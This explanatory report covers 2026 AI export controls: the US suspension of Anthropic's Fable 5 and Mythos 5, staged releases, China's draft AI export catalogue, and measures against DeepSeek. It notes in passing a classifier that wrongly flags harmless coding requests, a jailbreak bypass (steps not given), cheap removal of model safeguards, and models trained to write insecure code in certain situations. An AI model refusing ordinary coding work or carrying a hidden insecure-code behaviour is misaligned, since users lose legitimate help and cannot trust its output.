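Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls. He wrote on X that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion and that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's app and API, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as it could.

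S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal. The reversal was legally complete, but "partial" describes what happened to Mythos 5 in practice quite well. Anthropic announced that it would keep coordinating with the government to extend Mythos to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence for any of them. The order had given the government influence over which customers got Mythos, and that influence continued after the order ended.

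### What users lost and what they got back

Fable 5 was unavailable for about nineteen days. Most people probably lost little, since it had been available for only three days and they could go back to an older Claude model. Security teams lost more. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when its access ended, so an order meant to reduce risk interrupted an ally's safety testing. Americans also lost access, although the order did not cover them.

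Fable 5 was more restrictive when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, Fable notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A programmer who asks Fable why a login page keeps crashing might therefore get an answer from the older model.

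Some false alarms are hard to avoid because programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so their requests can look the same to a filter at that stage. Anthropic gave no figure for the additional false alarms and promised to reduce them over the following weeks.

Rerouting to Opus 4.8 is a strange remedy for this bypass, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Rerouting makes more sense as a precaution against whatever Fable can do that Opus can't. For the flaws in Amazon's report, it seems to have inconvenienced users while providing very little protection.

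The price of access also changed. Until July 7, subscribers on most paid plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance. After that, they needed usage credits. Anthropic did not link this change to the government's demands.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign its own engineers to help. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors would probably not have welcomed the risk that the government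 might cut off access to its main product again.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes an attacker, and how easily someone could learn the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two. It might well score high on the other two, because asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. A shared scale might therefore not have prevented the dispute, since the two sides could have agreed on every score and still disagreed about which mattered most.

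### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) calls Legion a Canadian startup, while The Next Web describes a San Jose company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. The second description fits the legal argument better, because the order barred those developers directly. An American firm with only American staff would have had a weaker case, because the government could reply that Anthropic had decided to cut the firm off.

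According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the order went beyond the export control and emergency powers statutes and asked the court to set it aside. It also planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is hard to take literally, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion argued that a company can't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension, but any rival that relied on Fable lost access the same evening. The argument is stronger for competition with rivals that used another developer's models.

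Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether Commerce may treat access to a model as an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that without clear rules "every company building on American AI faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The government could also withdraw a future order before a court rules on it. It withdrew this one after eighteen days, and few lawsuits reach a ruling that fast. US courts can sometimes decide a case after the dispute is over, if the dispute was too short to litigate and is likely to affect the same party again, but Legion did not continue its suit. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, did not join the suit. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after it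 refused to allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

### Staged releases and approved customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the day Lutnick sent his second letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it began with around 20 companies at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

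Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress reads this clearance as the moment when government approval became a formal step.

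The GPT-5.6 episode is some evidence that the administration wasn't simply punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding since February. It also asked OpenAI, a company it was on much better terms with, to hold back. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic received an order after it refused. The Center for American Progress concludes that OpenAI had noticed what happened to its rival.

A staged release disrupts users less than a shutdown because they keep everything they already rely on, but it is harder to contest. OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6, with no published order or legal ground they could have challenged in court.

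The practice divided Trump's allies. The day after the order, David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned that the country was departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

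In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that developers used to make this choice and ran their own programmes for cyber defenders, Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, because picking the first customers is different from approving a launch. OpenAI's announcement supports the sources, at least for GPT-5.6, because the company said it had told the government about its partners' participation.

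The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. It therefore covers companies like Anthropic but not models like Kimi, which Anthropic says can do the same things that alarmed officials in June. A voluntary framework could hardly bind a Chinese developer anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for such models.

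Companies that want early access need to get on the list of "trusted partners". In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and described widespread confusion about the programme.

The secrecy also favours companies that are already large. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that big developers had read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests a sensible compromise in which the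 tests stay classified, but developers can use a public threshold of computing power or capability to see whether the review covers them.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. One open question was whether developers in the scheme may still share models with foreign governments, which matters to bodies like the UK institute that lost access in June.

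### The position in December 2026

Commerce has withdrawn the June controls, but it has not given up its claim that it has the authority to impose them. Anyone abroad whom Anthropic serves can use Fable 5 without a US export licence, and the November chip rule did not change this. Anthropic also released a newer Mythos model in November.

Officials have been open about using that claim as leverage. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes an October interview in which Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep the labs in line. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and handles the government's relationship with the developers. He cited the June order as proof that the administration would act, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another option. Commerce had cited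 foreign military intelligence in its June letter, but Michael described export controls as a way to discipline American companies.

Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Until Commerce publishes some, foreign customers of American developers can't look up which models the government might restrict or how much warning it would give. Even current restrictions are hard for outsiders to discover. The June order became public within hours because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. If another developer received such a letter and quietly delayed a model or dropped some foreign customers, its users might never learn why.

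## What does China restrict, and what can users abroad still get?

China has published the criteria for its controls, which the US government did not do in June, and has not restricted most hosted access. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a national list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Under the draft, people abroad could still use Chinese models through an app or API and download models that are already public. A foreign company that wanted to run an unpublished large model on its own servers would have to wait for the developer to get a licence.

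### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), combined two measures in Announcement No. 48. One is a draft and the other took effect the same day.

The draft would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which the government has revised several times since 2001. Its AI entries concern large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. Another 17 entries concern biomedicine and solar panels. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft, so the word "implements" in the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) is wrong for the list. The announcement gave no date for the final version, so anyone planning a deal needs to check whether the ministries have since adopted it.

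The measure already in force is a duty to register. Until the revised Catalogue takes effect, a company must register on a ministry website before it exports any technology on the draft list, and exports already under way count too. Four situations trigger the duty:

- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, for example of a patent
- a licence that lets someone abroad use technology held in China
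- a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China
- anything else the ministry asks a company to register

The third trigger looks like a response to Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. The case pushed the government towards general rules, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang.

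Exporters register by telling the ministry who they are, what they are exporting, to whom, for what use and at roughly what price. The announcement doesn't mention an approval step. English headlines such as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) make registration sound more like a permit than it is. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to 钛媒体's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek had registered too.

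The Catalogue is one of China's two export control systems. The other, under the Export Control Law, covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, 2026) describes the two as parallel but not fully overlapping. A model that can be exported freely under one could in principle need a licence under the other. A new licence requirement for certain legged robots and their software starts on December 29, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). This requirement is separate from the AI list and does not finalise it.

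### What makes a model restricted

A large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same figure as in the US rule that BIS rescinded in November.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The parameter test will probably restrict many models long before the compute test does. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about a tenth of 10^26 operations. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters could take about as few if it had a similar number of active parameters and trained on a similar amount of text, but it would still be restricted for its size. A developer could avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, perhaps with little loss in quality.

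The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. Neither 荣 nor Yuyuan Tantian names a ranking to use, and leaderboards often disagree. A model also drops in rank whenever a competitor releases a better one, so a developer might need a licence in March for a model it could export freely in June. But unlike the two fixed thresholds, this test adjusts automatically as models improve. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the Catalogue, but it would have to revise the list each time.

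Several well-known models already meet one of the tests. According to 荣, three of them have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has fewer but ranks in the top ten.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Public weights? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Public version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion | Yes | Public version exempt |
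| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Public version exempt |

Training data can also make a model restricted, whatever its size. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation of the draft by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), says that models trained on China's "important data" would need a licence and that nobody could export models trained on its "core data". Both terms come from China's data security law, which treats core data as the more sensitive class, covering matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. A foreign customer can't check what a model was trained on, so would have to rely on the developer's word.

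The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An agent with the same abilities but an ordinary commercial purpose would be restricted rather than banned. One test for high performance is whether an agent can split a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps. Good commercial agents may well meet that test already.

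The restricted list also includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, the ability that alarmed US officials in June. If the final text defines it broadly, a general-purpose model that is good at finding bugs could need a licence even if it meets none of the three size and ranking tests.

### How a developer gets a licence

A developer can't get a licence to export a prohibited technology. For a restricted one, China's regulations on technology imports and exports require two reviews. The developer applies to the commerce ministry, which reviews the application with the science authorities and has 30 working days to decide. If they approve it, the developer gets a letter of intent, and only then may it negotiate the substance of a deal and sign a contract. It then submits the contract and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence. The two reviews can take nine weeks in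 total, not counting the negotiation.

Under the draft, some exports would get much faster treatment, called automatic licensing. These include open-source releases, data centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. In these cases, a company could basically export as soon as it had reported, the ministry's spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

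Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's neutral technical criteria with American rules that sort countries into friends and rivals. The criteria are neutral, but the spokesperson also promised extra help for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the recipient's country would still matter somewhat.

### What counts as an export

The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. By that test, a developer doesn't export a restricted model when foreigners use it through an API, an app, a website or an online software product. What he called lightweight deployment on the user's own device, presumably a small model on a phone or laptop, isn't an export either, but installing a restricted model on local servers abroad counts as one.

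China's approach is nearly the opposite of the one Commerce took in its June letter, where access alone was enough to trigger controls. It fits the technology better and protects the developers' income from foreign subscriptions.

The exemption has limits, though. The spokesperson gave it for restricted models and didn't mention hosted access to prohibited ones, such as a model trained on core data. And if a Chinese developer puts a copy of its model in Frankfurt to serve Europeans faster, its customers still only use an API, but the weights have left China. The spokesperson said automatic licensing can apply when the model runs on the company's "own cloud" abroad, or in similar cases where the risk is fairly controllable. He presumably meant the developer's own cloud, because otherwise any customer with a server could claim automatic licensing.

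In *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (虎嗅, 2026), Dolphin Research argues that the 2-trillion limit directly hits Moonshot's distribution of Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud, and that the draft puts pressure on the business of licensing models to foreign hosts for a share of the revenue. 荣 thinks the public version of Kimi K3 faces no real restriction, and both may be right. Anyone can already copy the public file, so a host that runs it receives no restricted technology from China. But if Moonshot gives the host an unpublished version, or engineers' help in running the model, that could be a transfer that needs a licence. Hosting deals often include such extras, so the risk to this business seems real, though smaller than Dolphin Research suggests.

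### Does the draft end large Chinese open models?

The draft controls exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the public version of Kimi K3 would stay available even if the ministries restricted their successors. The developer of a new model above one of the thresholds would need a licence to publish the weights, but it would be granted automatically.

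Pessimists can point out that publication currently needs no export licence. Once the list takes effect, the ministry would hear about every large release in advance, and it could stop granting such licences automatically without a new law. In July, regulators were also talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and about how to keep Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. These talks fit poorly with the spokesperson's description of the revision as routine.

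The same talks also allow an optimistic reading, because officials considered limiting downloads but then published a draft that makes open release one of the easiest ways to export a large model. A developer that keeps its weights secret may need a full licence for each foreign installation, while one that publishes them needs a single automatic licence. That gives companies a reason to publish, although few will give up a profitable closed model just to avoid paperwork. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) cites an unnamed brokerage analyst who said that the path abroad for general-purpose open models had become clearer, and that many foreign customers had held back because of compliance risks.

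The published text favours the optimists' view. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business magazine Caixin (财新), likewise describes limits on models above 2 trillion parameters, with automatic licences for future open releases. But the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are weak evidence of how the system will work, because the ministry is only collecting information at this stage. Much better evidence would be how long the ministry takes over the first model above 2 trillion parameters that a developer wants to publish under the final list, and whether it attaches conditions.

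### One European firm, three ways to get a model

Suppose the ministries have adopted the draft unchanged, and an engineering firm in Lyon wants to use a new Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters.

If the firm uses the model as a service, its engineers have to send their drawings to someone else's computers, but the firm needs nothing from the Chinese government. Neither does the developer if the model runs in China. If the developer serves it from its own data centre in Frankfurt, the developer will probably need an automatic licence, but the firm is unlikely to notice.

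The firm may want a private installation for that reason. If the developer hasn't published the model, it only has to register the deal until the list takes effect. After that, the installation is an export of restricted technology, and the developer has to go through the full two-stage procedure. The firm should then expect questions about who it is and what it will do with the model, and it shouldn't promise its own customers a start date.

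The third route is available only if the developer publishes the weights. The firm can then download them and install them on the same server without a Chinese licence, even though the result is technically the same as the private installation. Hardware is then the bigger problem, because at 4 bits per parameter the weights alone take up 1,250 gigabytes, more than twice the fast memory of the four-accelerator server described earlier. The firm could also pay a European cloud company to run the published weights, which involves no new transfer from China. But if it later asks the developer for an unpublished version tuned to engineering drawings, it will need a licence again.

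### Foreign models inside China

China has long restricted foreign AI services at home, under different rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including providers based abroad. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

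These duties fall on providers. The Interim Measures do not cover a company or university that uses a foreign model internally without offering it to the public, although China's rules on sending data abroad may still limit what its staff can type. Individuals are subject to a rule from the 1990s that requires international internet connections to go through state-approved gateways and forbids people to set up or use other channels. The rule applies regardless of which website or model someone uses the connection to reach.

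## How can a government keep a foreign model out of its own market?

China screens foreign AI services before it lets them reach the public. The United States has no such screening, and most Americans can legally use Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that Washington was relying on narrower measures, such as procurement rules. A government that wants to keep a foreign model out has a range of tools, listed here roughly from mildest to strictest:

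| Tool | Who must obey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nobody | US advisory on distillation, September 2026 |
| Ban on government devices | Public employees, sometimes contractors | TikTok on US federal devices |
| Procurement order | Public bodies and their contractors | US order on DeepSeek, July 2026 |
| Data-protection order | The company that handles the data | Italy's order on DeepSeek, January 2025 |
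| Removal from app stores | The stores or the developer | DeepSeek in South Korea, February to April 2025 |
| Commerce order on foreign technology | Usually the seller and its resellers | Kaspersky antivirus software, 2024 |
| Financial sanctions | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Russian banks since 2022 |
| Import ban | Anyone who brings the item in | A US Senate bill on Chinese AI, January 2025 |

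### Warnings

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of the Beijing company Zhipu. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT and Gemini since at least late 2024. They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used grey-market proxies, which hide where a request comes from. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique in general, but object to its scale here and to the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

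An advisory has no legal force, so a firm that runs Alibaba's Qwen models doesn't have to act on it. But officials can later cite its accusation to justify stricter measures. The White House had already accused Chinese companies of much the same thing in an April memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

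Companies can also act on such a warning. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October and banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks suggested that defences like these could reduce the need for the government to step in.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

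### Government computers and contracts

DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, and by mid-February federal and state officials were restricting it. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) calls the pace remarkable. Most of these early bans covered only government devices and networks. A clerk at a Texas state agency, for example, couldn't install the app on her work phone but could use it on her personal phone.

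Some device bans extend to contractors. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* shows that the federal ban on TikTok also covers contractors' information technology. A ban on one app doesn't stop an agency from buying a customer-service chatbot that uses a DeepSeek model, but a procurement order can.

The procurement system grew out of a 2017 case in which DHS told federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Congress then created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which investigates risky suppliers and recommends how to handle them (Mayer Brown, 2025). DHS issues the resulting orders for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The first such order, in 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, according to PilieroMazza's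 *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

On July 24, 2026, DHS ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to remove their products immediately or ask for an exception. The public didn't learn of the order until October 20. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which would include the chatbot. It doesn't cover national security systems, some of which Congress had already addressed in a December 2025 law.

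In *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, Li (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the order as telling agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. That description is too broad, because the order covers DeepSeek and its affiliates and doesn't stop an agency from running Qwen or Kimi.

DHS's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's own app than to its weights. The department says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' systems, and that officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information. None of this applies to a copy on an American server with no connection to DeepSeek. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The risk of conventional malware is manageable, because common file formats for weights hold only numbers and can't run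 code. However, a developer could train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and a buyer might not notice. That risk may be enough reason for a government handling sensitive data to choose another supplier, but it isn't specific to DeepSeek.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. If DHS counted from July 24, the deadline oddly passed on September 22, four weeks before the order was published. The agencies presumably knew about the order by then, but a small software supplier might not have.

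Outside the federal government, the regulation behind these orders requires only contractors and subcontractors to remove a product, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. PilieroMazza explains that a contractor may not supply a banned product to the government or use it in performing the contract. Contractors can still use it for other work. A consultancy therefore can't use a DeepSeek-based tool to summarise documents for the Department of Agriculture, but it may use the same tool for a supermarket chain. Keeping two sets of tools apart is a nuisance, so many contractors will probably drop DeepSeek altogether.

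Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Federal agencies may struggle to comply fully with the removal order because third-party uses are hard to track (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

### DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and South Korea

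Outside the United States, data-protection authorities have taken the best-known actions against DeepSeek. Unlike a procurement order, their actions can target a private company's service to the whole public. But their powers depend on how personal data is handled, so they can do little about a model that runs on the user's own machine.

Italy acted the quickest. In late January 2025, its data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered the two companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order applied only to DeepSeek, so Italians who found another way to reach the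 service did not violate it.

In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of data to China lawful or withdraw its app voluntarily. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The stores have to examine such a report and decide for themselves whether to remove the app, but they risk liability if they keep offering it after an authority has explained why it is illegal.

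DeepSeek cooperated most with South Korea. After talks with the country's privacy regulator, it suspended new downloads from local app stores in February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores within days. Separately, public bodies restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February.

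All three actions applied to the app, not the model's weights. A hospital in Milan could still download DeepSeek-V3 and run it on its own servers, and a German cloud company could offer the same model to its customers. This makes sense if the concern is data reaching China. The hospital itself would be responsible for handling its patients' data in compliance with European privacy law.

The Korean case also shows that this kind of tool is useful when a regulator objects to something specific that the company can fix. The company fixed enough of the problem to return to the market. A government that objects to a model because it is Chinese has no comparable way to settle the dispute.

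### Stopping the seller: Kaspersky and TikTok

The US Commerce Department has a much broader power. An executive order of May 2019 lets it block or set conditions on deals involving information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from countries it regards as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. Commerce must first find that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. It can act against one company or a whole class of products, as it did in January 2025 with Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The rules list AI among the technologies Commerce may review.

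Kaspersky is the main precedent for action against a single software company. Seven years after DHS had removed its products from federal agencies, Commerce shut the company out of the wider American market:

- From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new sales to Americans.
- From September 29, it could not send updates to existing customers, and American firms could not resell its software or build it into their own products.
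- Commerce said that people and businesses who kept using the software would face no legal penalty, though they did so at their own risk.

Commerce could exempt users without weakening the ban much, because antivirus software soon becomes of little use without constant updates for new threats. It could cut off the supply of updates and expect most customers to stop using the software on their own.

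The same approach would work less well on open-weight models. An order modelled on the Kaspersky ban could close DeepSeek's app and API to Americans and stop American clouds and download sites from offering its models. But copies already on private servers would keep working. They would take months or years to fall behind newer models, and their owners could keep improving them without DeepSeek's help.

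Commerce could go further, because the 2019 order also covers the "use" of foreign technology. But the ICTS powers rest on IEEPA, the sanctions statute, so that statute's protection for informational materials limits them too. Federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok in 2020 partly because of that protection.

Congress avoided that problem in April 2024 by writing a separate statute for TikTok, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It forbids app stores and internet hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update a covered app, unless its owner sells it to someone outside the adversary's control. A violator can owe up to $5,000 for each user who got or kept access as a result. For a store that went on supplying a million users, the maximum would be:

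$5,000 × 1,000,000 = $5 billion

The TikTok statute has no penalty for users. It took effect in January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld it. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until mid-February, but people who already had the app lost access for less than a day, because President Trump promised not to enforce the law. A deal to transfer the US business to a mostly American-owned joint venture closed in January 2026.

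The statute as written would probably miss most AI models. It covers services with more than a million monthly active users, where people create accounts and share content with each other. An ordinary chatbot doesn't clearly fit that description, and a weights file doesn't fit it at all. But Congress could copy the design and forbid download sites and cloud hosts from supplying models from named developers. At the statute's penalty rate, a site that let 20,000 Americans download a banned model would face a penalty of up to $100 million. Few sites would risk that, even if their lawyers thought the law was vulnerable to a court challenge.

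A forced sale would make much less sense for a model with open weights. TikTok's new owners can change how the app works for everyone who has it, but a new owner of DeepSeek could change only the next model, not the copies people had already downloaded.

### Why the Entity List doesn't stop a download

Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet Americans can still download its models. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, describes the list as a soft blacklist under which US suppliers need hard-to-obtain licences to sell to a named firm.

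But the list is an export control, so it restricts what goes to Zhipu. An American user who downloads the model receives weights from Zhipu and sends it nothing except perhaps a request for the file.

| What an American does | Does Zhipu's listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Downloads published Zhipu weights and runs them at home | No |
| Sells Zhipu an American chip | Yes |
| Emails Zhipu unpublished code that fixes a fault in its software | Generally yes |
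| Posts the same fix on a public website | Generally no, because published code falls outside the EAR |
| Pastes an unpublished engineering design into Zhipu's own chatbot | Probably yes, because the design goes to Zhipu |

The last row matters to an engineer who pastes her employer's technical files into Zhipu's hosted service, because she may be exporting them to a listed company. Asking the service for a recipe doesn't carry that risk, and neither does running the model on her employer's server.

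The listing hasn't kept Zhipu from building strong models either. According to the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology rated Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anyone can download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

DeepSeek has so far stayed off the list. In June 2026, Stan reported, citing Reuters, that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration held back because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October the administration still had not listed any Chinese open-weight developers over distillation.

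A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but it wouldn't make DeepSeek's models illegal to use. It could still cause problems for American companies that host them. A cloud company that wants to offer a new model on launch day may need to exchange unpublished code or test results with DeepSeek, and some of that could require a licence. Other hosts might drop the model simply to avoid explaining to customers why they offer a listed company's product.

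### Sanctions and import bans

If the Treasury imposes blocking sanctions on a company under IEEPA, Americans generally may not pay it, provide services to it or receive services from it. Blocking DeepSeek would therefore immediately bar Americans from using its API. The effect on weights that anyone can download for free is harder to predict.

IEEPA's protection for informational materials covers imports as well as exports. The Treasury usually limits it to material that already exists when the deal is made. On that reading, a finished weights file has a decent claim to protection, but a version the developer tunes to a customer's order does not. It is still unsettled whether weights count as informational materials at all, because Legion dropped its lawsuit before a court ruled on the question.

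Paid licences would be easier to cut off. According to the House report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. An American firm couldn't sign such an agreement with a blocked company, so it might have a copy of the model but no right to use it commercially.

On October 21, 2026, China's commerce ministry objected to recent US sanctions on Chinese companies for alleged "theft of trade secrets", in the same statement as its complaint about the DeepSeek order. The statement, as Li reports it, doesn't name the companies or the US law. This matters to users because sanctions differ in what they prohibit. A US statute in force since January 2023 lets the president choose penalties for companies that steal important trade secrets, ranging from blocking all their property to denying them government contracts. Only some of these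 would stop an American from buying the company's services. A customer can check for sanctions on a company by searching for its name on the Treasury's sanctions lists.

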